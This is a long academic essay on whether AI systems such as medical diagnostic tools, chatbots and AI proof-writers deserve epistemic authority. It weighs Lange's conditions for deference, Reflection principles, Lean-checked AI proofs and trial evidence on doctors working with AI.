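*Of opaque oracles*, a paper in the journal *Synthese*, argues that AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample to Koskinen, because researchers can depend on its predictions without anyone fully understanding the network. They can do so if experiments have established its reliability for the purpose at hand and if competent, trustworthy people carried out the evaluation. Scientists still have to trust each other, but to evaluate the system well rather than to understand it fully. This is the best reply to Koskinen, and it seems to me to succeed for protein structures, where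 experiments can determine the right answer. It needs an addition for diagnosis, because no experiment shows how many needless biopsies are acceptable. But hospitals can choose that trade-off openly, by setting how suspicious a spot must look before the system flags it.

Mizrahi extends the demand for accountability from science to authority in general. He argues that if language models cannot take responsibility for their outputs, they should not be treated as authorities worthy of our epistemic respect. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that they cannot take responsibility, because doing so requires an agent that takes on commitments and regards its actions as its own, whereas a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs in a way learned from data.

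The weaker part of Mizrahi's argument is the link from responsibility to authority. Accountability is a sign of reliability because people who will suffer for their mistakes tend to take more care. But a doctor who has good test results for the system already has direct evidence of its reliability and does not need that sign. Hauswald's forager did not vouch for anything either, yet the beginner had good reason to avoid the mushroom. Perhaps we owe respect only to those who can answer for themselves. Mizrahi would then be right that language models do not deserve it, but the doctor would still have the same reasons to believe a reading.

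### Indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. In 2024, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this distinction to ChatGPT, arguing that it produces text without regard for whether it is true. Mizrahi's other argument against treating language models as authorities builds on this claim.

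A natural objection is that indifference, in Frankfurt's sense, is an attitude, and software may have no attitudes. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* makes this objection and compares language models to formal systems such as grammars, which nobody would call insincere. This may settle what to call the models, but users still want to know whether anything in the process favours true answers over false ones.

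*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes text generation by a language model as a random walk on a graph. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats. The answer is the path these draws produce. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, so the paper argues that an answer is accurate only when the probable words happen to match the facts or when some outside mechanism constrains them. It adds that larger models become more fluent without becoming more valid.

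They then divide human judgment into seven stages and set beside each what a language model does instead:

| Human judgment | Language model |
|---|---|
| Perceiving the world and other people | Receiving a text prompt |
| Making sense of the situation | Splitting the text into tokens |
| Memory, intuition and learned concepts | Matching patterns in numerical representations |
| Emotions, motives and goals | Statistical inference through the network's layers |
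| Reasoning and combining information | Combining information from the surrounding text |
| Monitoring one's own errors and confidence | Producing an answer regardless, sometimes an invented one |
| Judgment guided by values | Predicting what is probable |

Some of these differences lead to distinctive mistakes. A model given only a transcript may classify a threat such as "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, because the transcript omits the speaker's tone. Tokenization can split "therapist" into "the rapist".

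A language model can be described as a random walk whatever its accuracy, which depends only on the probabilities it has learned. One could also describe a pocket calculator as a walk on a graph, in which the path from "7 × 8 =" leads to "56" with probability 1. The calculator has no concern for truth and represents no world, but it is right every time. Similarly, if a language model puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer for 99 questions in 100, sampling from it gives the correct answer about 99 percent of the time.

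Those probabilities come from more than imitating text. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors mention that developers also train their models further, but give this little weight. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for answers that a computer has verified, which directly favours correct answers over merely plausible ones. Quattrociocchi's team could respond that the reliability then comes from the checker. But they describe human judgment in a similar way, as slow and biased but kept in check by the world, other people and institutions. If outside correction can make human judgment reliable, it is hard to see why it could not do the same for a machine.

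How a system was built is still useful evidence about where it is likely to fail. A model that learned mostly from text may do badly on things that people seldom write down, and its false answers read as smoothly as its true ones, so users can't tell them apart by fluency. Testers who know about these weaknesses can choose harder cases. The charge of bullshit largely doesn't apply to the liver system, because its developers trained it to match diagnoses rather than to continue sentences.

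Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes that we judge the quality of what a model produces and stop asking about its attitude. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, holds that people can learn even from bullshit when the truth is within their epistemic reach, which I take to mean that they can recognize a good answer once they have it. A programmer can do this by running the code a chatbot suggests, but a patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together usually can't, and so needs to know how often the chatbot gets such questions right.

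Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also worry about what they call epistemia, in which people feel that they know something without having done the work of judging it. This could happen even if an AI system's answers were always correct. But a patient who trusts a good doctor also skips that work, and authorities exist largely to spare people from it. The worry applies better to people who stop judging things they could and should judge for themselves.

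The same paper denies that language models are epistemic agents, while *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, states that they increasingly function as such agents. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because the Google paper defines an epistemic agent as something that can pursue epistemic goals autonomously and shape what people collectively know. A chatbot that searches the web and writes a summary for millions of readers could do both without having any beliefs.

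### Telling someone and being a sign

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot vouch for a diagnosis as a colleague can. Whatever prevents us from holding a machine responsible for its actions also prevents us from holding it accountable for the truth of its outputs, so every responsibility gap brings a "testimony gap" with it. They conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

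Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. On this view, the words "the lesion is malignant" on a chatbot's screen have no more literal meaning than letters traced in sand by the wind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the suggestion that a model could give its outputs meaning by deferring to how humans use words.

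Even if an AI system's output has no literal meaning, a doctor can learn from it, just as people learn from smoke that something is burning. A probability is still useful under this argument, because she can read it as she reads a thermometer. Chatbots are harder to read this way. A thermometer has one scale, and its maker can check every mark on it, but a chatbot produces sentences that nobody has seen before. To know what a new sentence is a sign of, the doctor must first take its words in their ordinary sense, so she has to read the chatbot as though it were speaking even if she wants to treat it as an instrument.

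Bell turns this "as though" into a method, borrowing from Mary Hesse, who studied how scientists reason with models. Physicists who picture a gas as a crowd of billiard balls know that molecules collide like the balls but have no colour, and they investigate the similarities they are unsure about. In the same way, an AI system resembles a human witness in having a track record, but it probably lacks any intention to inform. Other points of comparison are open to research. The witness then serves as a model for the AI system, so people can call the system's output "testimony" without claiming that machines testify.

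Bell offers this as an alternative to stretching old concepts or inventing new ones for AI, which he says Hauswald, Ori Freiman and others do. Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier proposed that people can have "quasi-trust" in instruments. As Koskinen reports their view, users may hold an instrument to norms about how it ought to work, but this falls short of the moral trust that scientists place in each other. Mizrahi mentions a similar view from He and Yang. They propose that if a source robustly displays artificial versions of truthfulness and caution, a belief based on its artificial statements is justified unless something counts against it. In *Knowledge from AI*, whose abstract the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective posted in November 2025, Orestis Palermos instead uses John Greco's idea of massively shared agency to challenge the assumption that a system without intentions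 cannot testify.

Bell's approach gives the doctor most of what she needs, as long as she remembers where the comparison fails. A colleague who says she is certain puts her reputation at risk, but a chatbot has nothing similar to lose. The doctor should therefore give weight to a chatbot's expressions of certainty only if tests show that it is right more often when it makes them.

Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion is more convincing for reports than for private beliefs. A diagnosis in a patient's file is an assertion that surgeons and insurers will act on, and somebody has to take responsibility for it. Sparrow and Flenady also warn of the opposite danger, that people will have to answer for claims they never really made. If software drafts every liver report and a radiologist has 30 seconds to sign each one, her signature makes the diagnosis look like her testimony, though she may not have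 formed an opinion about the scan.

### Both an instrument and an expert

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, adopt the view that doctors owe their authority to the scientific method behind their practice. They argue that doctors look for causes they can ground in empirical evidence, while medical AI finds statistically accurate correlations. On this view, as long as medicine requires causes as well as correlations, AI cannot be an authority in it and should be used as a tool by doctors.

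Correlations can mislead. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent the asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

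That model went wrong as a guide to treatment, where doctors need to know what will happen if they intervene. The liver system is used to detect whether a tumour is there now, and a correlation between how a spot looks and the result of a biopsy can be enough to do that well. Researchers can also test whether using the system improves patients' health, even if nobody can explain how it recognizes a tumour. They can randomly assign patients to doctors who use it or doctors who don't, then compare how the patients fare. Kerasidou and Kerasidou thus have a good reason for keeping correlational systems away from treatment decisions, but a weaker one for doubting the systems' diagnoses.

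Their conclusion also assumes that a tool cannot be an authority. Majszak and Sartori question this in a reply to Boisseau, who had attacked the analogy between AI and human experts. They regard AI as a novel case of something that might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The liver system has features of both. Hospitals buy it, test it and switch it off like any other machine, but when its result conflicts with the doctor's judgment, she has to decide which is more likely to be wrong, as she would with a colleague. The philosopher Eamon Duede similarly accepts that scientists can have good grounds to believe that deep learning models are reliable, but argues that these grounds are of a new kind.

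Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether accountability is part of being an authority or part of the institution around one. Suppose the company that made the liver system goes bankrupt and nobody takes over its obligations, but the software keeps running. Mizrahi would presumably say that the system was never an authority. Sparrow and Flenady would presumably say that its readings justify belief only if someone else, such as the hospital, now answers for them. For Hauswald, who ties authority to reliability, the readings are as authoritative just after the bankruptcy as they were before it. He seems to be right, because the bankruptcy does not make them less accurate. But if the hospital buys a new scanner within the next year and nobody is responsible for testing the software on it, the doctor will no longer know how reliable the system is.

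## The case for deferring only under stated conditions

When a hospital buys a new scanner and nobody retests its diagnostic software, the doctor has a specific reason to stop relying on the software until somebody runs the tests. Lange bases a general rule on reasons like this one. He argues that people should believe a proven system by default but hold back in four kinds of situation, and he offers this rule as a replacement for preemption.

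### What is wrong with preemption

Lange draws three objections from an older debate about human authorities and argues that AI makes each of them more serious.

One problem is that an authority can be much better informed than you and still lack something you know. If you replace your reasons with its verdict, you lose that information. Lange cites Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who discuss this problem although they defend preemption. Lange expects people to be especially careless with AI systems. Because a system is usually right and they cannot see how it works, they may assume that it has considered whatever they know. The doctor might assume, for example, that the system compared the new scan with the one from ten years ago, when it received only the new one.

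Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption can keep people in badly misguided communities. Someone who grows up in a sect may sincerely judge that its leader is wiser than they are. Preemption would then require them to set aside their doubts about the leader, which were their best chance of getting out. Lange thinks AI could be even harder to break away from, because algorithms also influence what users see, and because AI systems show no hesitation or accessible reasoning that might reveal a bad authority. The second reason applies less to current chatbots, which often express doubt and write out their reasoning, although what they write may not be how they reached the answer.

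The doctor's hospital could end up in a similar trap, even though the liver system does not control what she reads. If the hospital's doctors always adopt the system's diagnoses and never biopsy spots it marks as harmless, the system's mistakes enter the patient records as facts. A developer who tests the next version against those records may then count the same mistakes as correct and overestimate its accuracy.

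The remaining objection, which Lange takes from Jäger, Katherine Dormandy and Arnon Keren, is that people who preempt give up their own grounds for belief and may end up understanding less. A doctor who defers to a specialist can usually work out roughly why the specialist reached a conclusion, because the two have similar training. If she defers to an opaque system, she may have no reasons to replace the ones she gave up.

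How much this matters depends on what she needs. If she only needed to know whether the spot is cancer, she would do well to replace weaker grounds with stronger ones, even if she couldn't see what the stronger ones were. But she also has to explain the diagnosis to the patient and notice if later test results don't fit it. Both are difficult if she has stopped thinking about why the spot looked harmless.

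### Four reasons to hold back

Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the doctor adds the system's output to her other reasons. In practice, she should defer unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
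- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the last case, she can weigh her reasons against the system's answer herself, or she can give the system the missing information, if it accepts it, and ask again.

The rule sets no threshold for how strong her reasons must be, but the earlier figures can supply one. With the system right on 90 percent of scans, the doctor right on 70 percent and their errors independent, the system was right in 27 disagreements for every 7 in which she was right, or odds of 3.86 to 1 in its favor. For simplicity, suppose that half of all spots are cancer and that the system and the doctor are each as accurate on cancers as on harmless spots. These odds then hold whichever of them suspects cancer.

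Further evidence for her answer divides these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among harmless spots than among cancers. She should believe her own answer only if that ratio is above 3.86.

Suppose the patient has not lost weight, and that this is true of 80 percent of patients with harmless spots and 50 percent of those with cancer. The ratio is only 1.6, so the system's answer is still the better bet. But suppose older scans show the same spot, unchanged for ten years, and that this happens with 60 percent of harmless spots and 5 percent of cancers. That ratio is 12, which is easily enough. These percentages are invented, but they show why a vague good sign and a decisive old scan should not count equally. Each row below the first adds one fact to the original disagreement:

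| What the doctor knows | Odds for the system | Chance that the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they disagree | 3.86 to 1 | 79% |
| The patient has not lost weight | 2.41 to 1 | 71% |
| The system is only 60% accurate on such cases | 0.64 to 1 | 39% |
| A second system, also 90% accurate, agrees with her | 0.43 to 1 | 30% |
| The spot has not changed in ten years | 0.32 to 1 | 24% |

She must also avoid counting any evidence twice. If she knew about the patient's weight when she first judged the spot harmless, her 70 percent accuracy already reflects it.

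The 60 percent row illustrates Lange's first condition. Perhaps developers tested the system only on adults, and this patient is a child. If the system's accuracy falls to 60 percent on children while hers stays at 70, then in a hundred scans she alone is right on 28 and the system alone on 18, so she is right in 61 percent of their disagreements. The system's reading is still useful, because when the two agree they are right 78 percent of the time (42 scans out of 54).

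She can't rely on the 60 percent figure, because nobody has measured it. If the system's accuracy on children were 80 percent, it would still be right in most disagreements, and she may be worse at reading children's scans too. Using the system outside its tested domain is a reason to be less sure of it, but doesn't show that her own judgment is better.

In the row with the second system, two equally reliable sources disagree and cancel out, leaving the doctor with her own 70 percent. But under Lange's wording, one disagreeing source would be enough to suspend deference, no matter how many others agree. If the doctor consulted ten independent systems, each right 90 percent of the time, at least one would disagree with the majority on 65 percent of scans, even though the majority would almost always be right.

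The odds also depend on how common cancer is. Suppose only one spot in ten is cancer. In a thousand scans, the system then marks a spot as cancer and the doctor judges it harmless 90 times. Only 27 of those spots are cancer, so the doctor is right in 70 percent of these disagreements. The system is still right in 79 percent of all disagreements, because it is right in 243 of the 250 cases where only she suspects cancer. Before deferring, she should find out how often the system is right when it alone marks a spot as cancer. She might order the biopsy anyway, since a 30 percent chance of cancer is worth investigating.

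### Adopting an expert's probability

Philosophers who work with probabilities have a more exact rule of deference. If you learn that an expert's probability for some claim is *x*, your own probability should become *x*:

P(claim | the expert's probability for the claim is *x*) = *x*

Under a Reflection principle, a doctor who learns that the system gives cancer a 90 percent chance should give it the same chance. This resembles preemption, since her own opinion doesn't affect the result. But the principle applies only when the system's number is all she has learned. If she also has ten-year-old scans that the system never saw, she needs a further step, such as the division above.

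*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein et al., 2021) found that Reflection principles fail for modest experts (those not certain that they deserve deference). Suppose the doctor defers to whichever source is the best judge of liver scans. That source is a system that gives cancer a probability of 90 percent, but it also assigns some probability to another source being the best judge. It therefore gives only 80 percent to the claim "the best judge's probability for cancer is 90 percent". The doctor has just learned that this claim is true, so she is certain of it. But the rule requires her to adopt the best judge's probability for every claim, including this one. That would make her only 80 percent sure of a claim she is certain of, which is impossible.

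Under New Reflection, a popular repair, a person adopts the opinion the expert would hold after learning that it was the expert. This removes the contradiction, but Dorst and colleagues object that it is too weak, because it lets her defer to someone she also regards as an anti-expert, roughly a person whose opinions tend to point away from the truth.

One proposed rule is that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's opinions than your own. This is provably equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

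The expert's numbers need not be exactly right for this. Suppose a system reports 90 percent for spots of which 97 percent are cancer, and 10 percent for spots of which 3 percent are. Its figures are too cautious, so a doctor who knows this should not simply copy them. But if all she knows herself is that half of all spots are cancer, she would never do worse by letting the system choose whether to treat. An overconfident system that reports 99 percent when the true figure is 80 will wrongly recommend an operation that is worth the risk only above 95 percent. She may still want its readings, but she should not let it make that decision.

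This rule also explains why the ten-year-old scans matter. Before she found them, she might have preferred the system's opinion for every decision about the patient. Afterwards, her opinion contains information that the system's lacks, so for some decisions she should no longer prefer the system's. The rule is strict enough to exclude a source that is worse for only a few decisions. Lange's list is easier to use in a clinic, but it doesn't show which decisions a doubtful system is still good enough for.

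### Preemption with exceptions?

As a rule about which answer to believe, Lange's proposal is very close to a careful version of preemption. Both require the doctor to defer if none of the four conditions holds, and defenders of preemption accept exceptions too. Grundmann lets a layperson reject an outrageous claim when other authorities disagree with it. In Raz's example, the arbitrator's decision replaces the arguments he heard, so evidence that never reached him can still count.

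The two views differ more over how confident the doctor should be. She should be 90 percent confident if she preempts, but 79 percent if she also counts her own opinion. If an operation is worth the risk only above 85 percent, she would operate if she preempts and order more tests if she counts her own opinion.

Weak reasons can also add up. Suppose she finds three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, like the patient's steady weight. None alone would justify overriding the system, but their combined likelihood ratio is 4.1 (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6), just above the threshold. She would change her mind if she weighed the total evidence, but not if she preempted, because she would then dismiss each sign in turn.

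So Lange's total evidence view differs from preemption, but much of the difference is hard to see in his rule because it covers only whether the user should defer. A preemptionist can reply that doctors cannot estimate likelihood ratios reliably and will find three weak signs whenever they want to. If so, preemption would be a useful safeguard against self-deception, but that would not make it the right account of what the evidence supports. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors override systems at the right moments.

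### Who can check the conditions

A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug will struggle to apply most of the conditions on Lange's list. She probably doesn't know which medical questions the chatbot has been tested on, or whether it keeps making the same mistake about drugs like hers. To recognize a comparable authority, she would already need to know how reliable her sources are. She can easily check only the last condition, because she knows what she told the chatbot. If she forgot to mention her kidney disease, she can add it and ask again.

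Doctors would also have trouble applying Lange's second condition, which requires somebody to notice recurring failures. Lange himself objects to preemption partly because AI systems give so few signs when they fail. If a doctor learns the true diagnosis in 20 of her cases a year, a system that is right 90 percent of the time would be wrong in about two of them, too few to show a pattern. A hospital or regulator that collects results from thousands of patients could find a pattern.

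She must therefore often defer to an institution about when to defer to the system. The institution can publish its test results and outsiders can repeat the tests, so this is less circular than it sounds. But relying on the institution moves most of the work from the user to the people who build, buy and monitor the system.

Lange accepts much of this. He thinks few current systems meet his requirements, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to detect problems. He concedes that companies under commercial pressure may find these requirements unrealistic, but he considers them justified where mistakes are dangerous. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come closest to meeting them, if they have gone through rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question odd results.

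He also sees advantages in keeping users alert. Doctors who must watch for exceptions keep practising their skills, and the chance that they will catch errors gives hospitals a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values. That reason holds only if doctors catch more errors than they introduce. If doctors who can overrule a system are less accurate than the system alone, accuracy would be a reason to remove their veto, and keeping it would need a different justification.

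### Proofs that a machine can check

In October 2025, Lange could still cite a report that listed competition-level mathematics among AI's weaknesses. A year later, AI models were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Mathematics is a useful comparison with medicine because people can check a proof without knowing anything about who or what produced it.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and for decades nobody lowered the exponent. Theorists came to assume that nobody could, and on that basis argued that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumption with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The lower exponent saves only about one percent for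 a million numbers, so the result is important for theory rather than practice.

Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. Researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM into a question about triangles in a network. Answering that question amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. Claude's algorithm adapts a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out the operations that serve only the unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other methods, without success. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, worked out its consequences for other problems and took full responsibility for the paper. They could check the proof themselves, so they did not have to take Claude's word for it.

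Most people cannot do that, but a proof checker can do part of it for them. Claude also verified the paper's main results in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, it does not matter that an AI system wrote it.

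A result about the Fourier transform shows how little an outsider may need to know. The transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and since 1965 the standard way to compute it has taken about N log N operations for N samples. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the minimum is about N times the square root of log N in the usual theoretical model, which counts only weighted sums of two values. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Lean proof on an Apple computer in about four hours and found no unfinished steps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. To test the checking itself, Ikesan also tried a version of the theorem with a deliberately wrong exponent, and the software rejected it.

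None of this requires judging the mathematics of Fourier transforms. But the guarantee covers only what someone has written in Lean. The same preprint draws a conclusion about multiplying polynomials that the Lean proof leaves out, so readers still have to rely on the written argument for that conclusion.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. A mathematician who forgot this could write a theorem about differences that was true in Lean but not the one she had in mind. The kernel would accept a correct proof of it without warning.

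This gap came up in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper does, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean statement with its paper, and it warns in its notes that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says".

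People can often close this gap without reading the proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider declined to judge the proof but read its Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound. Another OpenAI paper proves a famous partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function involved (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), so an expert can read it in an afternoon.

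But somebody has to check that each formal statement matches the original problem, and there are many statements to check. The release containing that paper covered 372 problems, and 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

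If a mathematician has a Lean proof and has carefully checked the statement it proves, most of Lange's conditions no longer matter. The theorem is true even though the AI system may be working far outside its tested domain or have a long history of errors. The doctor's closest equivalent is a biopsy, but it carries a risk to the patient, and the doctor is often consulting the system to decide whether to order one.

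### Knowing that, without knowing why

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Some mathematicians complained that nobody could survey the whole proof. AI has made this complaint more pressing, because people may not understand even the main idea of a proof that AI produces.

David Harvey co-invented what was, until October, the fastest known method of multiplying very large whole numbers. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), he describes trying to understand an AI-written paper that improves on it. After two weeks of hard work, mostly spent questioning Claude, he understood only a small part of the paper. He considered the result plausible, and wrote that a Lean proof would greatly increase his confidence if a "(human?) Lean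 expert" had checked the definitions and the main statement.

Harvey also guessed that thousands of AI chats around the world had found the argument correct, since otherwise people would have heard. But if most of those chats ran on the same few models, they probably shared blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among thousands of independent referees.

On a reliabilist view like Durán's, people can know that a Lean-checked theorem is true even if nobody understands its proof, because the checking is reliable. I think this is right. Experts already accept results on similar grounds. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then he could point to a Lean proof, a second company's paper and two simpler proofs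 posted by other researchers.

People who know a theorem but not the reasons for it may be unable to build on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argues that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could use them in all sorts of new ways, and that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned the release, objecting that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compares this objection to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all his strange new identities.

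The lack of understanding may not last long for prominent results. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different 3SUM algorithm that takes only about five pages to explain. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes mathematicians competing to shorten another of OpenAI's proofs, about prime numbers. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, got it down to three pages with the help of AI. Bryce Kerr, who produced his own version, generally asks an AI system for the main ideas rather than reading AI papers directly. He then tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

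These were famous problems, and many experts were waiting for an answer. Experts may never read hundreds of lesser results, and whether that is a loss depends partly on who would have used them. The new 3SUM algorithm immediately led to faster algorithms for many other problems because people had spent decades working out how those problems were connected. AI systems can now use such connections too, which weakens the argument that nobody can benefit from a proof unless mathematicians understand it. Many mathematicians would still want to know why a theorem is true, since that is why they took up mathematics.

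## Whether people judge better with AI advice

A doctor who reviews a diagnostic system's readings can improve on them only by correcting its mistakes. In the earlier example, the system is right on 90 percent of scans, the doctor is right on 70 percent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 scans, only the doctor is right on 7, and only the system is right on 27. If she overruled the system on exactly those 7, they would be right on 97 together. But whenever she overrules it on one of the 27, she replaces a correct reading with a wrong one. Because the 27 outnumber the 7, overruling the system at random lowers accuracy.

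Whether her review helps therefore depends on how many of the 7 she corrects and how many of the 27 she wrongly changes. If she corrects 80 percent of the 7 and wrongly changes 10 percent of the 27, the total rises to about 93. If she instead wrongly changes 20 percent of the 27, the total barely rises.

A better system makes her task harder. If it is right on 98 percent of scans, only 1.4 scans in a hundred are ones it gets wrong and she would get right, while about 29 are ones she would get wrong and it gets right. Her review helps only if she corrects the system in the first group at more than 21 times the rate at which she wrongly overrules it in the second. With the weaker system, the rate had to be only about 4 times as high.

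The ceiling of 97 assumes that she chooses between two answers to a yes-or-no question. In open-ended diagnosis, comparing two wrong answers might lead her to a third that is right. The ceiling is lower if her mistakes overlap with the system's, and would be 90 if she missed everything the system missed.

### Combinations of people and AI

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people,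 but did better than either alone when the people were better. Combinations lost accuracy in decision tasks and gained in creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have now analysed experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Their 2024 analysis found a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the two.

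The two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments, and results vary widely within each, so the larger shortfall does not show that people have become worse at using AI. The comparison is also slightly unfair to human-AI combinations, because when a person and an AI system are about equally good, luck can decide which scores higher and raise the score the combination has to beat. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so its AI systems tend to be weaker than the ones people use now.

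Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. A doctor who does something the system cannot, such as examining the patient, can add more than seven correct diagnoses in a hundred.

### Doctors with AI

The strongest evidence that AI helps doctors comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. The AI, Transpara, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44 percent less reading work and no more false alarms among healthy women. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were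 no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

AI also helps doctors find polyps during colonoscopy, though which doctors benefit has varied between trials. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial of 795 patients. Doctors using a system called GI Genius found adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous) in 59 percent of patients, compared with 47 percent without it. The gain was statistically significant only among experts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the same system in Norway and found a gain only among inexperienced doctors.

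Results are more mixed when doctors diagnose patients from a full case history. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 74 percent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez calls this the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but later trials have found larger benefits.

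In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked with a custom GPT that made its own diagnosis and then compared it in writing with the clinician's. The clinicians averaged 85 percent when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, 82 percent when they gave their own first, and 75 percent with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly better than the clinicians who used it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75 percent of 140 simulated consultations with AI and 65 percent of 120 without it. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 23.

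The design of the advice may explain some of the difference between these trials. Goh's doctors had to decide what to ask GPT-4, whereas the custom GPT flagged every disagreement. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found that a plain answer from a language model raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, though either gain could have been due to chance.

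In both trials that tested the AI alone, it scored higher than the doctors using it. But written cases favour AI, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence that it is wrong. The best-known medical demonstration is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers made up rating suggestions and presented them as the output of a new AI product. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

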